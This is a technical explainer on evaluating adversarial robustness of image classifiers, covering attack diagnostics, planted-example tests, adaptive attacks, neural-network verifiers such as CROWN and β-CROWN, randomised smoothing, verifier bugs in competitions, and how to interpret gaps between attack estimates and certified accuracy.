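Plotting the loss for a few individual images shows whether the attack is making progress. The loss should mostly rise from step to step. If it jumps up and down, a smaller step size may help. If it never changes, the gradient may be zero or the program may not be updating the image.

Pintor and colleagues turn some of these observations into automatic tests. One test gives a warning if the gradient is zero or the program cannot compute it. Another samples 100 points within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001 of the image and gives a warning if the loss at those points differs on average by 10% or more from the loss at the image. All ten images they tested on the Xiao defence triggered this second warning, which suggests that the gradient at one point poorly predicts the loss even a very short distance away.

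The record of a run can also reveal what Pintor and colleagues call silent success, where the attack finds an adversarial example but the program returns only the last image. This happened for 23% of the images in the original attack on the Xiao defence. Keeping those adversarial examples would apparently have lowered the estimated robust accuracy from 67% to about 44% without any extra steps.

An attack can fail even when its loss rises smoothly, because it may be climbing towards a poor local maximum or maximising a loss, such as cross-entropy, whose highest point is not an adversarial example. The plot should show the loss at each step as well as the best loss so far, because the best loss never falls and so always looks orderly.

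Passing a set of checks makes severe gradient masking less likely but does not rule it out, though some papers treat it as proof. *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that white-box attacks beat black-box ones, that PGD beats a single-step attack, that adding a gradient-free attack makes little difference and that the loss surface is smooth, and concludes that the proposed defences do not mask gradients. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) criticise treating Athalye and colleagues' five signs as a sufficient test, because some cases of masking do not show them. Athalye and colleagues had also warned that the signs might not cover every case.

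### Planted adversarial examples

A more direct test is to run the attack on a model known to have adversarial examples and see whether it finds them. Carlini and colleagues recommended trying new attacks on deliberately broken models. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) builds such a model from the defended network itself. Its binarization test, named for the new model's two classes, works as follows for each test image.

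1. Draw random points well inside the ball around the image, for example within half the radius, and add the image itself to this group.
2. Draw a second group of random points at distance ε from the image.
3. Pass both groups through every layer of the network except the last.
4. Train a new linear last layer to give the inner points one label and the boundary points the other.
5. Confirm that the new classifier labels every one of these points correctly, and skip the image if it does not.
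6. Run the original attack on the new classifier, starting from the test image.

Every boundary point is now an allowed image whose label differs from the original image's, so it is an adversarial example by construction, and an attack that finds none has failed. Most of the network is unchanged, so the new classifier usually keeps any features that could have masked the gradients. Zimmermann and colleagues also rescale the new layer so that its logits cover the same range as the original logits, since very large or small logits can make some attacks fail.

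They then try random sampling on the same classifier, using about as many points as the attack made queries. If random sampling also succeeds on most images, the planted examples are too easy to find, and passing the test is little evidence that the attack is strong.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the evaluations of 13 published defences, and 11 failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of the defences in those 11 evaluations, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two. Stronger attacks that broke the defences passed the test. The result shows that the test can detect bad evaluations, but not how common they are, since most of the 13 defences were already known to be weak.

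Defences that reject suspicious images need two versions of the test. The regular version plants only images that the detector accepts. An attack that ignores the detector might still pass this version, because the detector may rarely reject anything near the new decision boundary. The inverted version therefore plants only images that the detector rejects and requires the attack to find one of them. An attack that properly accounts for the detector should pass both.

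An evaluation that fails the test is untrustworthy, but the defended model may still be robust. Passing shows only that the attack can find the planted examples, and real adversarial examples may be rarer or harder to reach. The test also replaces the last layer, so it can miss a problem that arises there. An equivalent test may be difficult or impossible to build for classifiers without a linear last layer. The DLR loss needs a substitute in the test because it requires at least three classes.

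### Why a fixed ensemble does not replace an adapted attack

Carlini and colleagues argue that running even the best existing attacks with their default settings is not enough. Researchers designed and tuned these attacks on earlier models, and a new defence may break an assumption they all share. An adaptive attack is one that the evaluator builds after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of how it works. If the defence then changes, the evaluator has to reconsider the attack.

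Pintor and colleagues compared fixed and adapted attacks on seven defences that had looked far too robust under their original attacks. The fixed attacks were Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy and DLR losses. For the adapted attacks, they chose what to change based on the failures they had detected. The table shows the percentage of 100 images that were still classified correctly under attack.

| Defence | Original attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | Adapted attack |
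|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95 | 99 | 0 | 1 |
| k-winners-take-all | 67 | 35 | 28 | 9 |
| Random input transformations | 32 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Ensemble diversity | 48 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Detector by Yu and colleagues | 77 | 3 | 68 | 1 |
| JPEG compression | 74 | 51 | 70 | 1 |
| Deep neural rejection | 75 | 2 | 20 | 3 |

On four of the seven, one of the two fixed attacks came within two images of the adapted attack. On the other three, even the better fixed attack failed on at least 12 more images than the adapted attack did. The largest gap was on JPEG compression. Auto-PGD couldn't differentiate through the compression, so Pintor and colleagues ran it on the undefended network and transferred the results. The adapted attack used a differentiable stand-in and was designed to produce confident errors, which were more likely to survive compression. The comparison does not include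 FAB or Square Attack, so the full AutoAttack might have done better on some of these defences.

The results also show why an evaluator should find out how an attack failed. Deep neural rejection assigns suspicious images to an extra class. On some images, it gives every class almost the same score, so the denominator of the DLR loss becomes very small and the attack stops making progress. Ordinary PGD sometimes got stuck in the rejection class. The adapted attack took more steps and avoided raising that class's score.

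According to Pintor and colleagues, a 2020 study by Tramèr and colleagues found that evaluations of 13 defences published after Carlini and colleagues' guidelines had still overstated robustness. Addepalli and colleagues describe how one of the detectors in that study failed. It relied on the observation that noise usually changes a network's outputs more for adversarial examples than for natural images. An attacker who knew this could choose a natural image from another class and search for a perturbation that gave the network similar internal features. The resulting adversarial example then behaved like a natural image under noise. Evaluations of language-model defences have also overstated robustness, as attacks designed for a particular defence have often succeeded where a fixed set of attack prompts had failed.

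Software can automate part of the adaptation. Pintor and colleagues mention Yao and colleagues' Adaptive AutoAttack (distinct from Liu and colleagues' method of the same name), which tries many combinations of attacks, losses and settings on each model. It gives somewhat lower estimates than AutoAttack but takes much more computation. Pintor and colleagues' own procedure can fix some faults automatically, such as returning the wrong image, but they found no easy way to automate choosing a new loss, which still requires someone to understand the defence.

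An adapted attack can be faulty, so Carlini and colleagues recommend trying it on models known to be weak. They also suggest removing the parts of a defence one at a time. If a defence combines random resizing with adversarial training, for example, the evaluator can first fix the resizing to a single pattern and attack a network without adversarial training. If the attack still fails, it is probably faulty. Once it succeeds, the evaluator can restore each part in turn and see which one stops it.

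## Computing a certified lower bound

When even an adapted attack fails on an image, a verifier may be able to prove the image robust by finding a positive lower bound L(x) on its minimum margin. Verifiers usually bound the difference z_y − z_t separately for each wrong class t, so a CIFAR-10 image needs nine positive bounds, and L(x) is the lowest of them.

### A network with one input

A network with one input and two ReLUs is small enough to verify by hand. Suppose its margin is

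m(x) = 0.8 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), with |x| ≤ 0.5

and the unaltered input is x = 0. For positive x only the first ReLU is on, and for negative x only the second, so the margin equals 0.8 − |x|. Its minimum is 0.3, at both ends of the allowed interval, and the network is robust at this input.

PGD finds this minimum from almost any starting point. From x = 0.1, the margin falls as x rises, so the attack moves right and stops at 0.5 with a margin of 0.3. From x = −0.1, it reaches the same margin at −0.5. But a run that starts at exactly x = 0 never moves, because software usually sets the derivative of ReLU at zero to 0, which makes the whole gradient zero. The attack then returns a margin of 0.8.

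### Interval arithmetic

Interval bound propagation replaces each number in the network with a range. In the example, x lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and so does −x, so each ReLU outputs something between 0 and 0.5. The lowest margin consistent with these ranges is

0.8 − 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.2

The bound is valid, but it is negative, so it cannot certify robustness. Reaching −0.2 would require both ReLUs to output 0.5 at once, so x would have to be both 0.5 and −0.5. Each range is exact on its own, but the method ignores that both ReLUs depend on the same input. Tjeng and colleagues point out that interval arithmetic is exact for the inputs to the first layer of ReLUs, since the pixels vary independently. The error enters in later layers and tends to grow with depth.

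### Linear relaxation

CROWN keeps track of the shared input by bounding each ReLU with straight lines instead of fixed numbers. Suppose a ReLU's input z lies between l and u. If l is at least zero, the output equals z, and if u is at most zero, the output is zero. Otherwise the ReLU is unstable, meaning that it can switch state within the allowed set, and CROWN uses two lines:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), where α is any number from 0 to 1

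In the example, l = −0.5 and u = 0.5 for both ReLUs. The upper lines are

ReLU(x) ≤ 0.5x + 0.25

ReLU(−x) ≤ −0.5x + 0.25

When CROWN subtracts both from 0.8, the terms in x cancel and leave a lower bound of 0.3. This is the exact minimum, so CROWN proves the network robust.

In a deep network, CROWN works backwards from the margin, replacing the ReLUs with linear bounds one layer at a time, until it has a linear function of the pixels that never exceeds the margin. Minimising a linear function over an ℓ∞ box is easy, since each pixel value moves to one end of its interval according to the sign of its coefficient, as in a signed PGD step. CROWN requires the input range [l, u] of every unstable ReLU, so it has to bound the earlier layers first.

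The lower line matters when a ReLU's output raises the margin. A second network has margin 0.1 + ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) on the same interval, with a minimum of 0.1 at x = 0. With a slope of 1 for the first ReLU and 0 for the second, the lower bound is 0.1 + x, which falls to −0.4 at the left end. With equal slopes, the terms in x cancel and the bound is 0.1. An extension called α-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so if the search stops early or gets stuck, the bound is looser but still correct.

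A linear programming solver can use the line through the two end points and both conditions ReLU(z) ≥ 0 and ReLU(z) ≥ z. This often gives a tighter bound than CROWN with fixed slopes. But according to *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), such solvers are hard to run in parallel on GPUs, and CROWN can be orders of magnitude faster.

### Branch and bound

A verifier can also tighten a loose bound by dividing the allowed set into pieces and bounding each one. If it splits the example's allowed set at x = 0, the second ReLU outputs 0 throughout the right half and the first outputs between 0 and 0.5. Interval arithmetic gives a bound of 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 there, and the left half has the same bound by symmetry. The bound for the whole set is the lowest bound of any piece, so a single split raises it from −0.2 to 0.3. PGD also found a margin of 0.3, so the minimum margin is exactly 0.3.

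Splitting the input works well when there are few inputs. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and halving the interval of each one would create 2³⁰⁷² pieces. Verifiers for image networks therefore usually split on an unstable ReLU, creating one piece where it is on and another where it is off. With k unstable ReLUs there can be 2ᵏ pieces, but the verifier stops dividing a piece as soon as its bound is positive. The order of the splits matters a great deal, and one common strategy estimates how much each split would raise the bound, tests the few most promising candidates with a fast verifier, and picks the best.

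Simple bound propagation cannot fully use the condition that a ReLU split adds. Suppose the verifier splits the first example on its first ReLU and considers the piece where x ≥ 0. If it records only that this ReLU is on, without narrowing the range of x, it still allows −x to reach 0.5 at the second ReLU. Interval arithmetic then gives −0.2, the same bound as before the split.

β-CROWN includes these conditions by adding a multiplier β for each split. The second network shows how it works. In the piece where x ≥ 0, the first ReLU equals x. With a slope of 0 for the other ReLU, the lower bound on the margin is 0.1 + x. If the verifier minimises this over the whole interval, it gets −0.4, from a point that is not even in the piece. β-CROWN subtracts βx, with β ≥ 0. Since x is never negative in this piece, the subtraction can only lower the bound, which therefore stays valid:

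m(x) ≥ 0.1 + (1 − β)x

With β = 1, the bound is 0.1 over the whole interval. β-CROWN finds good multipliers by gradient ascent. Any non-negative multiplier gives a valid lower bound, just as any allowed slope does in α-CROWN.

Once the verifier has split every unstable ReLU, the network is linear in each piece and nothing is left to relax, so the method is complete. If time runs out first, the lowest bound among the current pieces is still a valid lower bound. Wang and colleagues report that branch and bound was up to a thousand times faster with β-CROWN than with linear programming on a set of CIFAR-10 problems. The tool they built around it, α,β-CROWN, won the verification competition in 2021, 2025 and 2026.

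### Mixed-integer programming

Tjeng and colleagues' verifier gives the whole problem to a general-purpose solver. For each unstable ReLU with input z and output y, it adds a variable a that can only be 0 or 1:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a)

When a = 1, these conditions force y = z, and when a = 0 they force y = 0, so they describe the ReLU exactly. The solver looks for an allowed input with a negative margin, which would be an adversarial example. If it shows that none exists, the image is robust. The first example has two of these binary variables, which gives four combinations of values. The combinations with both ReLUs on or both off are possible only at x = 0, where the margin is 0.8. The other two each have a minimum margin of 0.3.

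Such solvers also use branch and bound. They start by letting a take any value between 0 and 1. In the example, the last two conditions for the first ReLU become y ≤ 0.5a and y ≤ x + 0.5(1 − a), and averaging them gives y ≤ 0.5x + 0.25, which is CROWN's upper line.

Accurate ranges for the ReLU inputs avoid most of the computation, because a ReLU that cannot switch state needs no extra variable. Tjeng and colleagues first compute these ranges with interval arithmetic, then use linear programming only for ReLUs whose state is still undecided. On an MNIST network at ε = 0.1, using linear programming from the start raised the average time per image from 3.5 to 7.8 seconds. When they computed the ranges over all valid images instead of only the allowed set, verification took 58 seconds, and 0.47% of the images reached the 20-minute time limit.

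| Method | Lower bound in the first example | Complete for ReLU networks | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | −0.2 | no | about two runs of the network |
| CROWN | 0.3 | no | backward passes to bound each layer |
| α-CROWN | 0.3 | no | CROWN again at every step of the slope search |
| Branch and bound with β-CROWN | 0.3 | yes | up to 2ᵏ pieces for k unstable ReLUs |
| Mixed-integer programming | 0.3 | yes | up to 2ᵏ combinations, with a linear program for each one the solver examines |

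With a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem, α,β-CROWN left 5% of 60,000 problems undecided on six networks trained to be easy to certify.

### Bounds for ℓ2 perturbations

Bound propagation works best on ℓ∞ boxes. For an ℓ2 ball, CROWN and its extensions build their linear bounds for a box that encloses the ball. With n pixel values, the corners of this box are √n times as far from the image as the edge of the ball (about 55 times for CIFAR-10), so the resulting bound can be very loose.

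Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SDP-CROWN*, measured the effect on a CIFAR-10 network with 65,000 units. Under ℓ2 perturbations α-CROWN certified 2.5% of the images and β-CROWN 5.0%. A much cruder method did far better, certifying 47.5%. It multiplies together the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a change in its input, which limits how fast the margin can fall. (In the first example, each of the two layers can stretch a change by √2, so the margin can fall by at most 2 × 0.5 from its starting value of 0.8, which again gives −0.2.)

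Semidefinite programming gives much tighter ℓ2 bounds because it tracks how pairs of units vary together. But its running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of units, and Chiu and colleagues consider it impractical above about 10,000 units. Their method uses semidefinite programming only to derive a better constant term for CROWN's linear bounds, with one extra parameter per layer. It certified 63.5% of the images and took 73 seconds per image.

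### Why verifiers run an attack first

If an image has an adversarial example, no valid proof of robustness exists, and a verifier may spend its whole time limit searching for a proof. *SoundnessBench* (2024) notes that verifiers therefore often run an attack before the proof search, which takes more computation. In the 2026 competition, NNV first tested a fixed number of simulated inputs, while Agate ran an attack and a proof search in parallel.

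SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool in the same competition, shows how much an attack can accomplish. It runs only PGD, CROWN and α-CROWN, in that order. In the main track it found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with 1,182 for α,β-CROWN, but it completed only 544 proofs, compared with 1,982. The counterexample totals make the two tools look closer than they are, because 662 of each tool's counterexamples came from a single benchmark of small text classifiers. SuperSimple also entered fewer benchmarks, but the difference in proofs was still larger than the difference in counterexamples.

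The margin loss suits an attack inside a verifier because it is the negative of the quantity that the verifier bounds. Targeted losses match the separate bounds for each wrong class. Restarts and output-diversified starting points take little time compared with a proof search, which might take several minutes per image, so there is little reason to use a weak attack.

The lowest margin the attack finds also indicates how precise a proof would have to be. The verifier can stop if this margin is negative. If it is positive, the true minimum is no higher, so the verifier's error has to be smaller than this margin. In the first example, PGD found a margin of 0.3, so interval arithmetic, which has an error of 0.5, cannot succeed without splitting. If PGD had found a margin of 0.001, a proof would still be possible, but the bound would have to be accurate to within 0.001, which might take very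 many splits. An evaluator with limited time can therefore start with the images with the largest margins after the attack.

A weak attack makes the proof look easier than it is. In the example, the run that starts at x = 0 finds a margin of 0.8, so an error of 0.5 would wrongly seem acceptable.

The comparison can also expose a faulty verifier. A valid lower bound cannot exceed the network's margin at any allowed input, so a verifier that returned 0.35 for the example would contain an error. According to Ladner and colleagues, a tool called ACT automates a similar check by running the network on sampled inputs and comparing the results with the computed ranges.

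### Randomised smoothing certifies another classifier

Randomised smoothing can give certificates for networks that are too large for the methods above, but the certificates apply to a smoothed classifier built from the original network. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, runs the original network on each, and returns the most common label.

Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ and the original network labels a noisy copy correctly with probability p, where p is above one half. The smoothed classifier then keeps the correct label within an ℓ2 distance of

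σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The worst case is a flat decision boundary. If the boundary lies at distance d from the image, then p = Φ(d/σ), and the majority label changes only once the image has moved the full distance d.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the evaluator estimates it from samples. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get the right label, the evaluator can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.9931, because a lower value would produce this result less than 0.1% of the time. With σ = 0.25, the certified radius is about 0.62. Each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of using a lower bound that is above the true p because of sampling error, whereas the bounds from CROWN or branch and bound involve no sampling.

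A smoothed classifier can be less or more robust than the original network. In the one-input example, the original network is robust for |x| ≤ 0.5. With noise of standard deviation 1.1, it labels 53% of noisy copies correctly at x = 0 but only 49% at x = 0.5, so the smoothed classifier is not robust on this interval. A second network is wrong only between x = 0.30 and x = 0.31, so an attack can succeed at 0.305. With noise of standard deviation 0.25, less than 2% of noisy copies fall between those values, so the smoothed classifier is right everywhere.

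In the last case, pairing the smoothed classifier's certificate with the attack on the original network would give a certified accuracy of 100% and an attack estimate of 0%. The lower bound would exceed the upper bound because the two figures describe different classifiers. The matching upper bound comes from attacking the smoothed classifier, with gradients averaged over the noise and success judged by the majority vote. The certificate and the attack must also use the same threat model. An ℓ2 radius of 0.62 does not cover the usual ℓ∞ box on CIFAR-10, whose corners are at an ℓ2 distance of 1.74 from the image.

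### Rounding errors in certificates

The proofs above assume exact arithmetic, but verifiers and networks both round. Near 10, neighbouring single-precision numbers are about 10⁻⁶ apart. If a verifier subtracts two such numbers and obtains a lower bound of 10⁻⁶, a single rounding error could have made it positive. A verifier can avoid this by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. PyRAT's developers claim that their tool, another competition entrant, handles floating-point error soundly when run on a CPU.

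A correct proof about the exact network may not hold for the program that runs it, because different machines can add the same numbers in different orders. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, found that the same counterexample could violate a property on one machine but not another. They therefore published two sets of scores, one with no tolerance and one with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶.

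The 2026 competition runs every submitted counterexample in a fixed software environment. If the output misses the required violation by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool still earns full points, but the organisers do not use the counterexample to mark another tool's proof as wrong. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes borderline results reproducible but does not establish which answer is mathematically correct. Certificates with bounds this close to zero are therefore worth recomputing in higher precision.

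### Finding bugs in verifiers

A claim of robustness is harder to check than an adversarial example because it normally depends on thousands of lines of verifier code. The competition awards ten points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, but it usually has no independent record of the right answer. It can detect a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample, so a false proof may go unnoticed when an image's adversarial examples are hard to find.

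*SoundnessBench* addresses this by planting counterexamples in advance. It trains networks to be wrong on chosen inputs but correct and robust almost everywhere else, so that an attack would be unlikely to find the planted inputs and the verifier would have to attempt a proof. The original benchmark has 26 networks and 206 planted counterexamples.

The 2025 competition included 50 problems of this kind, all with counterexamples. NeuralSAT nevertheless reported 12 of the properties as proved, and CORA reported 18. When Kaulen and colleagues allowed the tolerance of 10⁻⁶, the number of wrong answers in the main track rose from 5 to 17 for NeuralSAT and from 2 to 20 for CORA. These increases exactly match the numbers of false proofs, so the scoring with no tolerance had probably not penalised them. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for all 50 problems, but its own team had proposed the benchmark.

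In 2026 the benchmark had 60 problems, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 45 of them. SuperSimple's PGD attack found none. CORA claimed only 14 proofs this time, and the organisers recorded no errors for it. They recorded eight for NeuralSAT and one for α,β-CROWN, but their count combines false proofs with invalid or missing counterexamples. For example, Agate had 955 wrong results across the main track, many because a late bug corrupted the counterexamples it reported.

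Some false proofs come from the method itself. SobolBox samples inputs, uses optimisation to look for extreme outputs, and can report a property as proved if the outputs it found stay within the safe range, which treats a failed attack as a proof. Its developer describes these results as high-confidence but unsound. On the text classifier benchmark in 2025, SobolBox reported 795 proofs, and 382 of them became errors once the organisers allowed the small tolerance.

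The runner-up in 2026, Vibecheck, raises a different concern because its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant. The organisers recorded no wrong answers among the 3,108 problems it solved in the main track. This is good evidence against common bugs, but it doesn't rule out false proofs that no other tool could refute.

A verifier could instead output a proof that a small, separate program can check, so that users would need to trust only the checker. Ladner and colleagues say that requiring such proofs is a long-term goal of the competition. Until then, an evaluator can run a second verifier built on a different method and also attack the certified images. A single valid adversarial example for a certified image would show an error in the verifier or its setup.

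## Reading the gap between the attack estimate and the certificate

If the adversarial examples and the proofs are all valid, the gap between the attack estimate and certified accuracy equals the share of unresolved inputs. Some of these images have an adversarial example that the attack missed. The others are robust, but the verifier could not prove it. Robust accuracy therefore splits the gap in two:

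attack estimate − certified accuracy = (attack estimate − robust accuracy) + (robust accuracy − certified accuracy)

The first difference on the right is the share of images on which the attack failed, and the second is the share on which the verifier failed. A stronger attack can shrink only the first difference, and a better verifier can shrink only the second. We can't tell from the size of the gap alone how much of it comes from each.

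### Networks with a known robust accuracy

Tjeng and colleagues could compute both parts for a small convolutional MNIST network because their complete verifier resolved every test image. They used four versions of the network, each trained for a different radius. The certificates in the table come from an earlier linear-programming method by Kolter and Wong, which also supplied the training loss. Accuracies are in per cent, and the last two columns in percentage points.

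| ε | Certified | Exact robust accuracy | PGD | Missed by PGD | Robust but unproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94.18 | 95.62 | 95.89 | 0.27 | 1.44 |
| 0.2 | 82.50 | 89.32 | 90.46 | 1.14 | 6.82 |
| 0.3 | 64.97 | 74.21 | 77.30 | 3.09 | 9.24 |
| 0.4 | 37.51 | 51.02 | 60.78 | 9.76 | 13.51 |

At ε = 0.4 the gap contains 2,327 of the 10,000 test images. PGD missed an adversarial example for 976 of them, and the other 1,351 were robust. Both groups grow with the radius, but the images PGD missed rise from 16% of the gap at ε = 0.1 to 42% at ε = 0.4.

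PGD's share of the gap depends on how well the evaluator ran the attack. Tjeng and colleagues describe a single random start per image in their analysis of the missed examples, but they don't give the number of steps or the step size. A better attack would probably have lowered the numbers in the "missed" column.

In all four rows, robust accuracy is closer to the PGD estimate than to the certificate, but this is not a general rule. For a larger convolutional network trained for ε = 0.3, the complete verifier proved 75.81% of the images robust and found adversarial examples for all but 75.88%, while PGD estimated 80.30%. At least 4.42 of the 4.49 points between the PGD estimate and the verifier's certificate came from images whose adversarial examples PGD missed. The midpoint of these two bounds, 78.06%, would have overestimated robust accuracy by more than two points.

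### Repairing the attack

Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, asked how much of the gap came from avoidable faults in PGD. They identified three faults that also occur in ordinary networks with no special defence, and added a remedy for each:

- When cross-entropy is almost zero, its gradient is unreliable. The repaired attack computes the loss for the second most likely class instead.
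- A perturbation can switch ReLUs on or off, which makes the gradient at the current image a poor guide. The repaired attack replaces each ReLU with a smooth function when it computes the gradient.
- Some networks need many steps before PGD succeeds. The repaired attack starts in a direction in which the loss curves sharply, so that fewer steps are enough.

The attack applies these remedies in stages, and each stage runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to attack successfully. For a fair comparison, ordinary PGD had five random starts, the same number of runs as the repaired attack. Both used 50 gradient computations on MNIST and ten on CIFAR-10. The certified figures for the last three networks come from Tjeng and colleagues.

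| Network | Certified | Ordinary PGD | Repaired PGD | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small, ε = 0.4 | 52.40 (exact) | 54.96 | 54.09 | 1.69 |
| MNIST, large, ε = 0.3 | 75.81 | 78.96 | 77.35 | 1.54 |
| CIFAR-10, small, ε = 2/255 | 49.80 | 51.76 | 51.18 | 1.38 |
| CIFAR-10, residual, ε = 8/255 | 22.40 | 23.49 | 22.86 | 0.46 |

The repairs lowered the estimates by 0.58 to 1.61 points. On MNIST, most of the reduction came from smoothing the ReLUs, while on CIFAR-10 most of it came from changing the loss.

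On the residual network, Tjeng and colleagues' solver had already found adversarial examples for all but 22.71% of the images, so at least 0.15 points of the remaining 0.46-point gap come from adversarial examples that the repaired attack missed. At most 0.31 points are still unresolved.

Lee and Chandrakasan trained their own copy of the small MNIST network, so its exact robust accuracy differs from the 51.02% in the earlier table. Ordinary PGD with five starts missed 2.56 points on their copy, while the gap on the original was 9.76 points. The different weights make this a loose comparison, but it suggests that a weak attack caused most of the original misses. The repaired attack still missed 1.69 points, which Lee and Chandrakasan take as a sign that PGD has further faults or that the known ones can be fixed better.

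### Bounding the two parts when robust accuracy is unknown

Exact results are rare, but an evaluator can still learn something about the split by improving each method in turn. Let A be the attack estimate and C the certified accuracy. If a stronger attack lowers the estimate to A′ and a better verifier raises the certificate to C′, then

- the original attack missed at least A − A′,
- the original verifier failed to prove at least C′ − C,
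- and A′ − C′ remains unassigned.

The MNIST network by Zhang and colleagues has a certified accuracy of 93.32%. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy estimated its robust accuracy at 95.32%, two points above the certificate, and AutoAttack lowered the estimate to 93.96%. At least 1.36 points of the original gap therefore came from the weakness of the cross-entropy attack. Only 64 images in 10,000 remain unresolved, meaning they were neither certified nor successfully attacked.

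More often, a wide gap is mostly due to the verifier. The next table gives Wang and colleagues' results for CROWN and β-CROWN. The last row uses 200 test images, and the others use 1,000.

| Network | CROWN | β-CROWN | PGD | Gap with CROWN | Gap with β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, residual | 24.1 | 24.8 | 24.8 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 15.8 | 72.7 | 73.2 | 57.4 | 0.5 |
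| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | 42.1 | 51.6 | 55.0 | 12.9 | 3.4 |
| MNIST, five layers of 100 units | 16.0 | 69.9 | 84.2 | 68.2 | 14.3 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 21.5 | 46.5 | 65.0 | 43.5 | 18.5 |

On the residual network the two bounds are equal, so its robust accuracy on these images is exactly 24.8%. On the small convolutional network, at least 56.9 of the 57.4 points between the PGD and CROWN results are robust images that CROWN could not certify, so the gap is almost entirely due to CROWN rather than to a failure of PGD. The last two rows are harder to interpret because 14 to 18 points are images that were neither successfully attacked nor certified.

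*Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations* (Chiu and Zhang, 2023) gives a similar example for ℓ2 perturbations. An adversarially trained model kept 77.4% accuracy under PGD, but verifiers based on linear relaxations certified only 20.9%. Branch and bound with α,β-CROWN raised the certified figure to 67.2% before it ran out of time. The paper's own method, a variant of semidefinite programming that needs less computation, raised it to 76.2%. At least 55.3 points of the original 56.5-point gap were therefore due to the verifiers failing to prove robustness, and PGD had overestimated robust accuracy by at most 1.2 points.

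More computing time can sometimes narrow the gap. On a small MNIST network under ℓ2 perturbations, where the PGD estimate was 54%, Chiu and colleagues certified 32.5% of the images with SDP-CROWN in 2.5 seconds per image. A full semidefinite method certified 53%, but it took about 0.3 hours per image and was too slow for all the other networks they tested.

### A gap that exact search did not close

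Even a complete verifier left a wide gap between the upper and lower bounds on robust accuracy for one of Tjeng and colleagues' MNIST networks. The network has one hidden layer of 500 units and was trained with bounds from semidefinite programming. At ε = 0.1, PGD left 88.49% of the images correctly classified. The verifier found more adversarial examples, which lowered the estimate to 85.64%, but it proved only 69.19% of the images robust. It reached its 20-minute limit on the remaining 16.45%.

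The residual CIFAR-10 network has 107,496 units, more than 200 times as many as the MNIST network, yet the solver reached its limit on only 0.31% of the images. Size is a poor predictor of how often the solver reaches its limit here because stable units, which cannot switch state within the allowed set, add little work. On average, only 1.8% of the residual network's ReLUs could switch, compared with 60% in the MNIST network.

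For the MNIST network, Raghunathan and colleagues' semidefinite method was weaker overall but certified 372 of the images on which the solver had run out of time. Evaluators can combine certificates, as they can attacks, because one valid proof is enough to certify an image. Adding these 372 images raises certified accuracy from 69.19% to 72.91% and reduces the unresolved share to 12.73%, with no further computation.

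### Gaps in the margin and in the radius

A count of unresolved inputs doesn't show how close each one is to being resolved, and some may be much closer than others. For each image, the true minimum margin lies between the verifier's lower bound and the lowest margin the attack found. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Image | Verifier's lower bound | Lowest margin found | Closest to a resolution through |
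|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.05 | 1.20 | a slightly tighter proof |
| B | −2.40 | 0.03 | a slightly better attack |
| C | −2.40 | 1.20 | neither |

Image B may still be robust, in which case no attack will ever succeed.

Wang and colleagues plotted these pairs of bounds for 100 random test images on each of two adversarially trained networks, one for MNIST at ε = 0.3 and one for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. They used 200 steps of PGD for the upper bound and considered only the wrong class with the second-highest logit. For every image, β-CROWN's lower bound was closer to the PGD margin than the bound from SDP-FO, a semidefinite verifier. β-CROWN took about three minutes per image, and SDP-FO took 178.

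Chiu and colleagues instead tracked the margin as the ℓ2 radius grew. For each of three networks, they averaged the bounds over 90 cases (ten images with nine wrong classes each). SDP-CROWN's average stayed closest to PGD's throughout, while α-CROWN's dropped quickly, especially on the largest network. They point out that the comparison is useful only while the PGD margin is positive, because once it turns negative an adversarial example exists and there is no robustness to prove.

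An average of lower bounds on the margin can be positive even when some cases are unproved. For example, bounds of 5 and −1 average to 2, although the second case is unproved. Margins from different networks are not comparable unless the logits have the same scale.

The radius is easier to interpret because it does not depend on the scale of the logits. On small MNIST networks without robust training, Tjeng and colleagues computed the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example of a chosen class. Under ℓ∞, the best lower bound from earlier incomplete verifiers was on average less than half of that distance. In their illustration, a network that is robust up to ε = 0.1 would be certified only up to 0.05. An image that is unresolved at the full radius may therefore be provably robust at a smaller one, and an evaluator can report that result separately.

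### Why certified training narrows the gap

Adversarial training lowers the loss on images found by an attack. Certified training lowers an upper bound on the loss, computed by a verifier. For each image,

loss found by the attack ≤ worst-case loss ≤ verifier's bound on the loss.

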